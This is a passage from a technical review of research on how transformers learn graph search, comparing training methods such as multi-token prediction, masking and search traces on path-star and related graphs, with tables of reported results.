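| Random | After | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | Before | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
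| Random | Before | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arm by arm | After | 1 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Arm by arm | After | 2 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Arm by arm | Before | 1 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

The successes on unbroken arms are weak evidence of search, because the model can find the goal and copy the token a fixed distance before it. If the list contains "4 8 | 8 2 | 2 7", for example, the first 8 is always six tokens before the 7. These runs do show that the position of the query matters. When the query comes first, every position in the edge list can attend to the goal.

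The second goal was meant to reduce overfitting. With 100 possible labels, almost no graph occurs twice, so a model can fit the training data through accidental correlations between some node in the list and the answer. If the ten-node example appears once with goal 7 and once with goal 6, only the goal can explain the different answers. On random edge lists with three or more arms, the extra goal reduced overfitting, but the models' accuracy stayed at chance.

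None of these changes blocks the shortcut or supplies easier subproblems. Even so, Frydenlund's encoder-decoder model learned to choose the first step in a few runs on random edge lists. The model reads the graph without a causal mask, then writes the path from left to right under teacher forcing. With one extra goal per graph, it learned the task in one of 11 runs with two arms and three of 11 with three arms. With two extra goals and three arms, it succeeded in five of 11 runs.

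### Too much supervision

Frydenlund's 2025 study attributes the usual failure to "supervision adulteration", or harmful excess supervision. A model's training inputs guide it as well as its targets. In the path-star task, teacher forcing gives the model the correct earlier nodes as inputs, which leaves only one target per path to teach the search. The study proposes training the model on parts of the search. On this view, training need not prevent the shortcut.

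To test this, Frydenlund reused the set-up in which models had failed on the standard task even with 100 million new examples and only as many labels as nodes. The models had eight layers, a causal mask and vectors of 64 numbers. The query came first, and Frydenlund ran each configuration five times.

One change was to hide some of the correct nodes during training, or to replace them with random nodes. If the 8 in the example is hidden, the model has to find 2 without it, which takes one backward lookup from 7. This blocks the shortcut for some predictions and gives the model an easier subproblem. A mixture of hiding and replacing worked in four of five runs on each of G(5, 5) and G(3, 9). The subproblem does not always match the search that the first step requires. For example, if 8 is visible but 2 is hidden, the model could find 7 by following two edges forward from 8, or copy it from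 the query.

Other changes left the shortcut completely intact. In one, the query could name any node on the arm, while the answer remained the whole arm. For the arm through 8, the three possible queries differ in difficulty:

| Query | What the first step requires |
|---|---|
| 4 8 | copying 8 from the query |
| 4 2 | one backward lookup, from 2 to 8 |
| 4 7 | two backward lookups, from 7 to 2 to 8 |

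The tests used only goals at the ends of arms, and 16 of 20 runs succeeded on arms of five nodes. Hu and colleagues had tried the same change without success, so Frydenlund repeated it under conditions closer to the original, with a fixed set of one million examples, 100 labels and the query after the graph. Only three of 20 runs succeeded, so an experiment with one or two runs could easily have missed the effect.

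Mixing arm lengths also helps. When training graphs had arms of two to five nodes, all 20 runs succeeded. The test graphs had the same mixture of lengths, but with two arms, a model that solved the shorter graphs and guessed on the longest would score only 87.5%, below the 95% needed to pass. Mixing the number of arms while keeping their length fixed did not help in any of 15 runs. This fits Frydenlund's account, since having fewer arms does not shorten the chain of lookups.

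Frydenlund also trained models mostly on trees and tested them on path-star graphs. In these trees, the arm with the goal can fork, and the answer must cover the side branch before continuing towards the goal. At each fork, the model must work out which child leads to the goal, much as it would in a two-arm graph. Edge lookup also fails whenever the answer jumps from the end of a side branch back to the main route. All 20 runs succeeded on arms of five nodes. Training on trees with up to four children per node worked much less well, and no run succeeded on graphs with four or five arms. Frydenlund suspects that the targets caused this, because they spread probability evenly over several acceptable children, as a model does when it guesses an arm.

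The last change, to the order of the edges, is the hardest to fit into this account. Frydenlund mixed the arms together but kept each arm's edges in order from start to goal, as in "4 8 | 4 5 | 8 2 | 4 9 | 2 7 …". A model with a causal mask then needs only one rule for connecting edges, instead of the two that a random list requires. All 15 runs succeeded on graphs with two to four arms of five nodes each, and three of five runs succeeded on G(5, 5).

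Ordering the edges makes the first step learnable without hiding any answers or adding easier paths. Together with the few successes of the 2024 encoder-decoder, this contradicts Frydenlund's stronger claim that practice on subproblems is necessary. There is much better evidence that such practice can be sufficient on small graphs. There is also much better evidence that the shortcut can remain, since models learned the first step under several changes that didn't affect it.

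### Predicting more than the next node

Researchers can also leave the graphs and answers unchanged and train the model to predict more at each step. Suppose the model has read the ten-node example and the start node, 4. The usual target is only 8, so training doesn't reward the model for finding 2 or recognising that 7 belongs to the answer. If 2 and 7 are also targets, as in teacherless training, the model can improve one lookup at a time.

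In Frydenlund's ranking method, node 8 should score higher than node 2, node 2 higher than node 7, and all three higher than every other node. For a node a that should rank above a node b, the loss is max(0, 1 − (score of a − score of b)), which reaches zero once a's score is at least 1 higher than b's. The method keeps the ordinary next-node loss, so the shortcut also remains. Ranking was the most successful of Frydenlund's methods on long arms. It succeeded in all five runs on G(3, 12), where the mixture of hiding and replacing nodes failed every time.

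Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2026), in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, use a similar idea. A second output layer learns to score tokens by how soon they will appear. In the example, the target gives weights of about 0.67 to 8, 0.24 to 2 and 0.09 to 7. Zuhri and colleagues compared this with ordinary training and with multi-token prediction, in which the model predicts the exact token at each of several future positions. They tested a version that predicts these tokens in parallel and one that predicts them in sequence, as the language model DeepSeek-V3 does. The percentages of correct test answers were:

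| Training target | G(3, 3) | G(3, 5) | G(5, 3) | G(5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 33.8 | 32.5 | 19.5 | 0.1 |
| Two tokens, in parallel | 100 | 59.0 | 19.6 | 0.1 |
| Four tokens, in parallel | 100 | 100 | 100 | 19.5 |
| Two tokens, in sequence | 100 | 32.5 | 100 | 19.2 |
| Four tokens, in sequence | 100 | 33.6 | 100 | 19.3 |
| Token order | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A model that guessed an arm and followed it would score 20% on G(5, 5). The models that scored 0.1% had not learned to follow edges reliably, so their scores are weak evidence about the first step. The failure of next-token training on G(3, 3) is better evidence. A single backward lookup solves that graph, so a long chain of lookups can't be the only obstacle.

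Next-latent prediction adds a training target inside the network. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) trains a small helper network alongside the transformer. The helper receives the transformer's final internal vector at one position and the next token, and predicts the transformer's vector at the next position. In the example, it receives the vector at 4 and the token 8, and must predict a vector from which the transformer can write 2. The helper cannot attend to the edge list, so the vector at 4 must already contain the information that 2 follows 8. The vector could in principle encode all three arms, but encoding only the arm with the goal takes much less information.

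The transformer still receives the correct nodes and can use edge lookup for its own predictions. At test time it works without the helper. Teoh and colleagues used the original conditions of 200,000 training examples and 100 labels, and trained the helper to predict as far ahead as the goal. Over five runs per graph, accuracy was close to 100% on G(2, 10), G(5, 5) and G(7, 7). Hu and colleagues' Belief State Transformer, which also learns to predict tokens backward from later ones, solved the first two graphs but began to fail on G(7, 7).

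Teoh and colleagues suggest that predicting one internal vector from another avoids shortcuts better than predicting tokens. Their path-star experiment does not rule out the simpler explanation that the helper provides more information per example. They also trained models on the Manhattan taxi routes, where the model stores the graph in its weights. Next-latent prediction raised the share of valid routes from 97.0% to 98.7%. It also raised success under forced detours from 85% to 95%, but multi-token prediction did just as well on the detours.

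Adding written output before the path can also help if its training target is informative. Frydenlund had models first list the nodes of the correct arm in any order, then write the path. All 20 runs succeeded on arms of five nodes, but only two of five succeeded on G(3, 9). Listing the nodes backwards from the goal would have made the task trivial, but the models did not learn to do this. Frydenlund also discusses Semformer, a language model that inserts special planning tokens before its answer and learns to encode the future nodes in them. Training the model to predict the set of future nodes worked nearly as well, while inserting tokens without a target did not help. The content of the added target therefore seems to matter more than the extra room for computation.

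### How multi-token prediction produces a backward lookup

*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, from April 2026, examines why one of these targets works. Its models have a shared network with several output heads (final layers that produce predictions, not attention heads). The first head predicts the next token, the second predicts the one after that, and so on. The training loss is the average of the heads' losses. At test time, the model generates text using only the first head.

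On G(2, 5), a model with 16 million parameters and one additional head reached 100% accuracy with 500,000 training examples, while next-token training stayed at 50% no matter how many examples it used.

To find the mechanism, the researchers studied a two-layer model on graphs with two arms of three nodes. One of their prompts contains the edges "3 7", "6 0", "7 2" and "3 6", then the goal, 0, and finally the start, 3. The correct path is 3 6 0. After multi-token training, the model finds 6 as follows:

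1. In layer 1, the final position, which holds the start node, attends to the position just before it and copies the goal, 0. In the same way, the 0 in "6 0" copies 6.
2. In layer 2, the final position searches the edge list for the goal. It finds the 0 in "6 0" and copies the 6 stored there.

The goal in the query also matches this search, so the model learns to ignore that position. The researchers call the process reverse reasoning, which on this graph amounts to one step of backward chaining.

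Next-token training misses this solution because of how layer 1 learns. At the start of training, layer 2 attends equally to all positions, so it can't yet use the goal to find an edge. The quickest way to improve the prediction of 6 is for layer 1 to attend to positions that might hold the correct first step. That node can be anywhere in the edge list, but never in the position just before the start node, because that position holds the goal. The gradient therefore reduces attention to the previous position, although the backward lookup depends on it.

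The second output head reverses this pressure because it must predict the goal and, in the simplified model, reads directly from layer 1. The goal is always in the position before the start node, so the gradient increases attention to that position. Layer 2 then has a much easier task because layer 1 already provides the goal and the two ends of each edge.

The result about next-token training gives only the direction of the gradient at the start of training and does not rule out a later reversal, although next-token training did fail in experiments with a similar simplified model. The convergence proof for multi-token training assumes that layer 1 is trained and frozen before layer 2 is trained. The resulting mechanism also solves only the first step. If the last token changes from 3 to 6, the model writes 6 again instead of 0, and the gradient that should correct this error is almost zero.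 Producing the complete path also requires the forward edge lookup.

The researchers then trained an ordinary transformer with eight layers, eight attention heads per layer and 25 million parameters on one million examples of G(5, 5). With next-token training, it reached 97% accuracy on the training graphs but only 20% on new ones. When it had to predict three tokens at once, it reached 100% on both.

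They averaged the attention for the first step over all heads and 544 test graphs. The next-token model attended mainly to the start node, in layers 7 and 8, while the multi-token model attended mainly to the goal, in layers 3 and 4. The multi-token model's attention fits a search that starts from the goal. But attending to the goal is only the first part of that search, and they did not patch the internal vectors to check whether the model then traces the arm edge by edge.

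### Filling in the path in any order

A left-to-right model must write the first step before the rest. Discrete diffusion models instead start from a fully masked answer and fill in the tokens over several rounds, in any order. On the ten-node example, such a model could write the goal, 7, in the last place, then 2 before it, then 8 before that, with only one backward lookup per round.

Frydenlund's 2024 study tested iterative masked models, which are closely related to discrete diffusion models. In training, they receive a random selection of the answer's nodes and predict the rest. The masks block part of the shortcut and create subproblems of varying difficulty. The best version had no causal mask anywhere and more than the six layers used in the other experiments. With random edge lists and one extra goal per graph, it succeeded in all 11 runs on graphs with two, three and five arms,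 and in ten of 11 on graphs with four arms.

The models apparently didn't use their freedom to fill in the nodes in any order, since they did equally well when they filled in the whole path in a single round. They must have been able to find every node within their layers, so the masked training and the free flow of information through the graph seem to explain the success better than the order of writing does. A version trained with every answer node masked did nearly as well, with 11, 11, 10 and 7 successes on graphs with two, three, four and five arms.

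### Results on the same graph

Most of these changes have a result on G(5, 5), where guessing an arm gives 20%:

| Change | Study | Model | Training examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges in order along each arm | Frydenlund | 8 layers | 100 million, all new | 3 of 5 runs |
| Some nodes hidden or replaced | Frydenlund | 8 layers | 100 million, all new | 4 of 5 runs |
| Any node on the arm as goal | Frydenlund | 8 layers | 100 million, all new | 2 of 5 runs |
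| Arms of 2 to 5 nodes | Frydenlund | 8 layers | 100 million, all new | 5 of 5 runs |
| Ranking of future nodes | Frydenlund | 9 layers | 100 million, all new | 4 of 5 runs |
| Iterative masked model, extra goals | Frydenlund | More than 6 layers, no causal mask | 2 million, up to 100 passes | 11 of 11 runs |
| Token order | Zuhri and colleagues | 14.2 million parameters | 300,000, 100 passes | 100% accuracy |
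| Four tokens, in parallel | Zuhri and colleagues | 19.6 million parameters | 300,000, 100 passes | 19.5% accuracy |
| Three tokens, in parallel | *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* | 25 million parameters | 1 million, 40 passes | 100% accuracy |
| Next-latent prediction | Teoh and colleagues | GPT-style transformer | 200,000 | close to 100% accuracy |

The rows cannot be ranked against each other. Some count runs that passed a threshold, while others give accuracy. Frydenlund's 2025 models saw 21 labels and did not repeat a fixed set of examples, whereas Teoh and colleagues used 100 labels and a small, fixed set. The two results for parallel multi-token prediction conflict, but the successful model had more than three times as many examples and a much lower learning rate, and either difference could explain its success. Comparisons within a study are therefore more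 reliable. Teoh and colleagues make the same point about the Belief State Transformer, whose original tests used 50 labels and new graphs throughout training.

### Why Saparov and colleagues' models succeeded

Saparov and colleagues trained models that learned path-star graphs and more varied graphs too, although their task looks almost the same as the one on which others failed. Frydenlund points to several differences:

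- Their models for path-star graphs had no causal mask.
- Their main training data contained an equal share of graphs for each lookahead, so the models could learn from easy cases first.
- Their best models trained on 883 million examples, compared with the 200,000 in Bachmann and Nagarajan's fixed set.
- They kept node labels and positions in separate parts of each vector and used a different optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights.

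Frydenlund considers the variety of graphs the most important feature. The experiments with mixed arm lengths support this, since that change alone turned complete failure into success in all 20 runs on arms of up to five nodes. Removing the mask probably helped too. When Frydenlund ordered the edges so that the mask no longer interfered, models learned the first step even on graphs of a single size. But removing the mask can't be essential, because Saparov and colleagues also trained masked models successfully on the varied graphs. Nobody has changed these features one at a time in their set-up, so the contribution of each is unknown.

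### A flaw in next-token training or a badly divided task

Bachmann and Nagarajan see the original failure as evidence of a flaw in next-token training. The best support comes from experiments that change only the training target. On G(2, 5), adding one output head raised accuracy from 50% to 100% with the same graphs and answers. If the data contained enough information for a model to learn the first step, training with the ordinary objective failed to use it.

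Frydenlund blames the task because its only difficult decision occurs once per example, always at full difficulty, and the rest of the answer gives no practice for it. Models learned this decision with ordinary next-token training and teacher forcing once the data included nearer goals or shorter arms. This refutes the general claim that next-token training can't teach a model to look ahead, but not the narrower claim that the ordinary objective fails on the original data where other objectives succeed. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a good training method should work on data without easier cases.

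A second experiment in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* partly supports both sides. It used binary trees in which every node along the route forks, so edge lookup alone never determines the next node. Next-token training now improved with more data and larger models, as expected under Frydenlund's account, because the later choices are easier versions of the first. Multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, especially with little data or small models, so its advantage can't come only from overcoming the shortcut. The results with limited data are more informative, because with enough examples a large next-token model might have memorised most of the possible trees.

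How much this matters outside graphs is less clear. On a logic puzzle with seven true-or-false variables, the same study found that multi-token prediction raised accuracy from 10.4% to 87.5%. On Countdown, in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target, it raised accuracy only from 60.3% to 64.9%. Teoh and colleagues found a larger gain on their version of Countdown, from 33.1% to 57.3%.

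On ordinary text, the differences are small. Teoh and colleagues trained language models with 1.3 billion parameters. Next-latent prediction raised their average score on standard tests from 58.8% to 59.2%, and multi-token prediction did not raise it. The small gains are weak evidence against a general planning flaw, since multiple-choice questions require little planning. Frydenlund expects the problem to occur mainly in tasks where a model has to reconstruct a graph from shuffled edges.

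The two sides also differ on whether the task tests planning. In one of Frydenlund's experiments, the model had to write the first step and the end of every arm as pairs before it gave the path (5 6, 8 7 and 9 3 in the ten-node example). To write these pairs, it had to follow each arm from one end to the other within its layers, but it didn't have to choose an arm. The models learned to list the first steps in numerical order but matched them to the ends at random, and only four of 80 runs learned the task. Frydenlund concludes that the difficult part is reconstructing the arm, not planning. However, a model that has to choose the first step before writing anything must trace the route internally, and Bachmann and Nagarajan describe the inability to do this as a failure to plan.

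## What happens as graphs grow

Most of the experiments on the first step used small graphs, and G(5, 5), the usual benchmark, has only 21 nodes. Saparov and colleagues studied whether a trained model can handle longer searches than those in its training data, whether a new model can learn from larger graphs at all, and whether more parameters help with either. They first tested models that must name the next node immediately, then models that read a written search.

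### Naive, star and balanced graphs

Saparov and colleagues generated their training graphs in three ways, always without cycles. For the naive graphs, they put the nodes in a line and gave each one between one and four parents from further left. The star graphs are path-star graphs with varying numbers and lengths of arms. The balanced graphs take more work:

1. Pick a lookahead L, with every value equally likely, and build a chain of L edges from the start to the goal.
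2. Attach other branches to the start, each L or L + 1 edges long, so that a shorter search cannot rule them out.
3. Add a chain that leads into the start. Otherwise the start would be the only node without a parent, which is a giveaway.
4. Add more nodes with up to three parents and three children each, so that the number of edges at a node reveals little about the route.
5. Shuffle the labels.

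With L = 3 and two extra branches, the second step produces the ten-node example or a slightly longer version of it.

Six-layer models trained on 883 million examples, with graphs of up to 41 nodes, performed very differently depending on the kind of graph they were trained on. The model trained on naive graphs had low accuracy even at a lookahead of 5. Its training data included such cases, but too few of them. The model trained on star graphs did reasonably well on balanced graphs and less well on naive ones. The model trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on all three kinds.

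A model trained on balanced graphs with lookaheads up to 12 also solved graphs with lookaheads of 13 and 14, but nothing longer. The longer searches fit into the same 128-token input and used the same labels, so only the lookahead was new.

### Larger graphs and larger models

Saparov and colleagues fixed the network at eight layers and raised the maximum graph size in steps. At each size they trained 14 models from different random starting weights. They counted a run as converged if it reached 99.5% accuracy on the training data within 236 million examples. The share of runs that converged fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Among the runs that converged, the lowest loss on new graphs rose with graph size, at an increasing rate.

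The model that failed at lookahead 15 had learned its training data, but most of the models for larger graphs never did.

Fourteen runs are too few to show whether success is rare or impossible. If one run in ten works, all 14 will still fail about 23% of the time. The training cut-off also matters, since the six-layer models had 883 million examples. The experiment also changes two things at once, because a larger graph means both a longer edge list and a longer search. The longest possible lookahead in a balanced graph is about half the number of nodes, 15 for 31 nodes and 20 for 41.

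To see whether more parameters help, Saparov and colleagues kept the maximum graph size at 31 nodes and varied the length of the vectors, with four runs per model size. Larger models reached a plateau sooner, at a loss of around 1, but model size had no visible relation to the amount of training needed to leave the plateau. Models with a causal mask and rotary position encoding had the same difficulties, as did models that read each edge as an English sentence. All of these models were small, and the researchers leave open the possibility that much larger ones might behave differently.

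### Reading a written search

Written steps should make the task easier. In the DFS version, the model reads the graph and a correct list of the nodes visited so far, then predicts the next node. This is easier than writing a whole search because the model never has to continue from its own mistakes.

The hard cases are the steps where the search returns to an earlier node, which these traces leave out. After 4 5 10 6 in the ten-node example, the model has to go back past three nodes to reach a child of 4, so the backtrack distance is 3. The training data contained every possible backtrack distance equally often.

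Three-layer models learned the task at every graph size Saparov and colleagues tried, which suggests that the required depth doesn't grow with the graph. Learning still became harder on larger graphs. At 35 nodes, larger models needed fewer training examples than small ones but used more computation, both per example and in total.

When Saparov and colleagues inserted random amounts of padding between the visited nodes during training, a seven-layer model became more reliable at larger backtrack distances. The padding varies how far apart two entries in the trace are, so a rule tied to fixed positions stops working. Padding did not help on larger graphs, where training already covered every distance.

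They also tried selection-inference, which splits each step of a search into two predictions. The model first selects a visited node that still has an unvisited child, then names one of that node's unvisited children. Suppose the search has followed 4 → 5 and 5 → 10. The valid selections are 4 and 10. If the model selects 4, the valid children are 8 and 9.

Transformers learned the selection well but did poorly at naming the child on large graphs, and wider models didn't help. This is surprising, because naming the child requires little more than looking up edges and excluding visited nodes. The gap may partly be because a valid selection is easier to guess. In the example, a random visited node is a valid selection two times in three, but a random unvisited node is a child of 4 only two times in seven. Larger graphs have more unvisited nodes, so a random guess at the child is less likely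 to be right.

### The distance that a fixed depth can cover

A limit on depth can also change which method the network learns. The simplified network of Ye and colleagues (October 2025) can triple its reach with each layer, so L layers are enough to determine connectivity in graphs of diameter up to 3^L. They also proved that an L-layer version with nonnegative weights must fail on some graph of diameter 3^L + 1.

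With two layers the limit is 9. Take a chain of nodes numbered 1 to 11 in order, with edges that run both ways:

- At first, each position lists its own node and that node's neighbours.
- After layer 1, each position lists every node within three edges. Node 1 has nodes 1 to 4, node 7 has 4 to 10, and node 8 has 5 to 11.
- In layer 2, node 1 can copy the list at node 7, because both lists contain node 4. It can't copy the list at node 8, because the two have nothing in common.

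Node 1 therefore finds node 10, nine edges away, but not node 11.

The correct answer for nodes 1 and 11 is still "connected", so training will raise their score in whatever way the weights allow. Ye and colleagues show that, if relabelling the nodes makes no difference to the network, its weights split into two parts. One spreads information along edges, as in the example. The other applies the degree heuristic, a crude rule that gives a high score to any two nodes that both have many edges, since in random graphs such nodes tend to belong to the same large component.

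In the loss function used for the proof, the gradient that lowers a disconnected pair's score always has size 1. The gradient that raises a connected pair's score has size (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the pair, so at p = 0.01 it is 99. A few connected pairs that the search can't reach may therefore outweigh many disconnected ones, and the degree heuristic is the only part of the network that can raise the scores of those connected pairs.

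The experiments broadly agree. Two-layer standard transformers trained on random 20-node graphs were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. On two separate chains of ten nodes each, they almost never got every pair right, even though the chains have a diameter of 9. They also failed on two separate groups of ten nodes each, in which every node links to all the others in its group. Every node has nine edges, so the degree heuristic wrongly treats all 100 pairs of nodes from different groups as connected. When Ye and colleagues trained the same architecture only on graphs with a diameter of at most 9, it generalised to the chains and improved on the two groups.

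Adding layers without changing the data did not help. The limit alone can't explain this, because three layers reach 27 edges and a graph with 20 nodes has a diameter of at most 19. Further tests suggest that training should also include graphs close to the limit. One-layer models, whose limit is 3, failed on longer chains after training on diameters of at most 2. A small share of graphs beyond the limit did no harm.

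The limit also cannot explain the difficulties that Saparov and colleagues reported. Even if the distance only doubled at each layer, six layers would cover 64 edges, and the longest lookahead in their experiments was 20.

Running the same layers repeatedly is one way to help a network handle longer paths. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) trained such a model to decide whether a path exists, on questions that required one to five edges. With enough repetitions, the model was always right up to eight edges, but its accuracy fell to chance at ten. A wider model also solved the ten-edge questions, so the first model was too narrow. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) also found that extra repetitions help on harder connectivity graphs only within a limited range.

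### When a larger graph is easier

Growth can have the opposite effect when the model learns one fixed graph from training. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov (2025) trained four-layer models on pairs of nodes from a single graph, each labelled with whether a path leads from the first node to the second. They then tested the models on pairs held out of training.

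In a grid graph, every node has coordinates, and edges can only increase them. Node (3, 2) is reachable from (1, 2) because neither coordinate decreases, but (3, 1) is not, because its second coordinate is lower. A model that finds suitable coordinates for the nodes can answer every reachability question by comparing them. One coordinate per node is not enough for a set of separate chains, because when two nodes are on different chains, neither can reach the other.

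On a two-dimensional grid of 100 nodes, accuracy was nearly perfect, and longer vectors helped. On 100 nodes divided into ten chains, longer vectors raised the test loss. What helped there was a larger graph. With the number of chains fixed at ten, test accuracy was close to 60% for 50 nodes, 80% for 100 nodes and 100% for 200 or more. (At most a third of the test pairs were connected, so answering "no" every time would beat 60%.)

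A larger graph provides more training examples in this setting. Ten chains of five nodes contain 100 connected pairs, of which Roy and Saparov set aside 40 for testing. Ten chains of 80 nodes contain 31,600. The improvement with size therefore comes at least partly from having more data and holding back a smaller share of it.

Grids with more dimensions and graphs with more chains were harder. In both cases, going from 100 to 400 nodes helped more than making the token vectors four times as long. This is compatible with the results for graphs given in the prompt, where a larger graph makes each example longer and the labels change every time, so the model can't learn coordinates for them.

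### What the trace has to contain

A search trace can record everything the model needs and still be hard to use. In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues had transformers write the order in which a search visits the nodes of a tree. The transformers easily learned breadth-first search, which visits all nodes at one distance before going further, but had difficulty learning depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before backing up.

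Before the model returns to a node's parent, it has to check that it has visited all of the node's children, and those visits are recorded across the whole trace. If it retrieves each visit correctly with probability r, it gets all k children right with probability r^k. At r = 0.99, that is 96% for four children, 72% for 32 and 28% for 128. In a test on trees with one root and k leaves, accuracy closely followed a curve of this form, with some deviation at k = 128.

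When each step of the trace also listed the children already visited, DFS became as easy to learn as breadth-first search. At node 4 in the ten-node example, the trace would show "visited: 5" next to the current node. The hand-built network of Dutta and colleagues also writes out the state of the search at every step, but as a vector instead of tokens.

Even with a complete description of the state, a transformer may choose differently depending on how that state was reached. Phua and colleagues then studied 3-SAT, a logic problem in which the model must set 50 variables to true or false so that about 200 conditions hold. The transformer chooses the next assignment or backtracks, while a separate program works out the consequences of each choice and marks contradictions. Two histories can lead to the same state, and the right decision is then the same for both. A standard causal transformer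 trained on whole traces chose the same action in only 71% of such pairs.

They then changed the attention mask so that each decision could draw on the problem and the current state but not on earlier decisions. The percentages of problems solved were:

| Training | Whole trace in the prompt | Only the current state |
|---|---|---|
| Whole traces, causal mask | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Whole traces, earlier decisions hidden | 28.9 | 93.4 |
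| 5,000 single states, causal mask | not tested | 69.3 |
| 100,000 single states, causal mask | not tested | 93.0 |

The new mask worked only when each step also described the full state. A model therefore needs the relevant facts close to the decision and something that discourages it from relying on the steps that led there. The external program has already found every contradiction, which makes the task narrower than it looks. The model doesn't have to predict dead ends, and attempts to teach it to do so didn't help.

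Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026), in *Planning with Transformers*, go further by removing old context altogether. Their small model can carry out DFS in mazes by receiving one block of instructions at a time while an external stack stores the rest. They also calculate how errors add up over a long plan. If the model errs on 0.1% of steps and recovers from at most 1% of errors, its long-run chance of being wrong is at least 9% when its context contains only relevant tokens. With a growing context and 50 possible tokens, the chance is at least 99%, because in their analysis irrelevant tokens push the error rate towards that of random guessing. A growing context doesn't always have this effect, since Ma and Sojoudi's hand-built network reads a growing trace and still makes every move correctly.

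### Written steps on problems larger than in training

The most direct test would be to train a model on search traces from small graphs and then have it write complete searches on larger ones, with the edge list in the prompt. Recent studies come close but don't do this. Ma and Sojoudi test on new graphs with the same number of possible nodes as in training. Futuhi and Sturtevant use mazes of several sizes, but train and test on the same sizes.

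Cheng and Zhang trained five versions of a four-layer model on questions where the answer was three to six edges from the start, then tested them on answers seven to twelve edges away. The version that wrote out the shortest path before answering was accurate within the training range but the worst of the five beyond it. The best two fed their internal vectors back as input and wrote nothing before answering.

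The cause was again the first step. Cheng and Zhang built pairs of graphs that had the same correct answer and the same total number of edges at each node, but swapped the roles of the start node's two children. The model that wrote a path tended to choose the child with fewer incoming and more outgoing edges, whether or not it led to the answer. This is poor evidence about written search in general, because a shortest path contains no dead ends or backtracking, so the model still had to choose its first node without exploring.

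A related test used graphs of calculations, where the model writes the value of each node in turn. According to *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025), models trained with written steps on graphs of up to 32 nodes still worked on graphs of about 40, but accuracy dropped quickly on larger ones.

| Study | Output | Training range | Beyond it |
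|---|---|---|---|
| Saparov and colleagues | Next node | Lookahead up to 12 | Solves 13 and 14, nothing longer |
| *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* | Yes or no, with repeated layers | 1 to 5 edges | Solves 8; the narrower model guesses at 10 |
| Cheng and Zhang | Shortest path, then answer | 3 to 6 edges | Poor at 7 to 12 |
| *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* | Values, node by node | Up to 32 nodes | Works at about 40, then declines quickly |
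| Yang and colleagues | Moves in a hidden tree | Depths 1 and 2 | Works up to depth 4, the deepest tested |

The last row is the most encouraging for written search, but that model has no edge list to read, so finding an edge doesn't get harder as the tree grows.

### Two layers are enough, yet training gets harder

A two-layer network can carry out DFS on graphs of any size, provided its vectors grow with the graph. Yet larger graphs were harder for three-layer models to learn. The two results concern different traces, which explains part of the conflict. Ma and Sojoudi's network relies on the returns recorded in its trace. The traces used by Saparov and colleagues omit them, so the models must find the most recent visited node that still has an unvisited child, an operation the two-layer proof doesn't cover. These models also had one attention head per layer, while Ma and Sojoudi's construction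 uses two side by side.

Too little width is an unlikely cause. Keeping track of which of 35 nodes the search has visited takes only 35 bits. The models' vectors had room for far more, with a separate place for every label and every position. Adding width also didn't reduce the compute needed for training. Width may still matter elsewhere, as it did for the model with repeated layers.

Gaps in the training data explain the degree heuristic and the weakness of naive training, but not the failure to converge on larger graphs. In the experiments on graph size, the generator kept producing new graphs and covered all lookaheads or backtrack distances evenly, so the models that failed to converge were failing on the same kind of graph they were training on. These experiments can't rule out that larger graphs simply need many more examples.

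Position encoding has a clear effect on longer inputs. In the 3-SAT experiment, the model with the new mask couldn't attend to earlier decisions, yet it solved 28.9% of problems with the whole trace in the prompt and 93.4% without it. Phua and colleagues attribute the gap to position numbers beyond the training range. Unfamiliar positions can't explain why new models have difficulty learning larger graphs, since their training covers every position. Rotary encoding didn't remove that difficulty, although it was tested only on the models that name the next node immediately.

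That leaves optimisation as the best-supported explanation, at least for those models. At intermediate graph sizes, some of the 14 runs converged and others did not, although they differed only in their random seed. Training could therefore reach suitable weights, but in many runs it did not. The evidence is less direct for DFS traces, because those models learned at every size and learning only became harder as the graphs grew.

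Ma and Sojoudi found no comparable slowdown in their simplified training. In their calculations, the exponent for the slowest part of the loss improved slightly with size, from 0.875 for 8 nodes to about 0.97 for 32, though the constant factor may grow. But their network, which has a fixed first layer and no exponential in attention, can add up any number of matches without reducing the weight of each. In ordinary attention, as in the hidden-tree model of Yang and colleagues, each visited child gets a smaller share when there are more children. No experiment has tested whether these smaller shares make larger graphs harder to learn.

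## Tests of large language models on the same graphs

Researchers have tested large pretrained models on these graphs in two ways. The models either name the first step immediately, which leaves the whole search to their layers, or write out a search before they answer. They fail differently in each case.

### Naming the first step at once

In *The Depth Ceiling* (April 2026), Xu and colleagues gave models path-star graphs with two, three, four, five or ten arms and accepted only the first step as output. The edges run both ways, and depth is the number of edges in an arm. The ten-node example has a depth of 3, so a model that traces the route back from the goal must take three hidden steps.

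Their small transformer has eight layers, one attention head and 1.6 million parameters. They trained it from scratch on one graph shape at a time, with up to 500 passes over 100,000 examples. At depth 3, its accuracy was perfect with two to five arms, but with ten arms it didn't even learn to name a child of the start node. At depth 4, the depth of the G(2, 5) graphs on which Bachmann and Nagarajan's models failed, its accuracy stayed at chance for every number of arms. More layers, more heads and longer vectors did not help.

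Large language models got somewhat further:

| Model | Preparation | Greatest depth above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Trained from scratch on 100,000 graphs | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Fine-tuned on 10,000 graphs | 3 |
| Qwen 3-8B | Fine-tuned on 10,000 graphs | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | Fine-tuned on 2,000 graphs | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B | Fine-tuned on 2,000 graphs | 5 |
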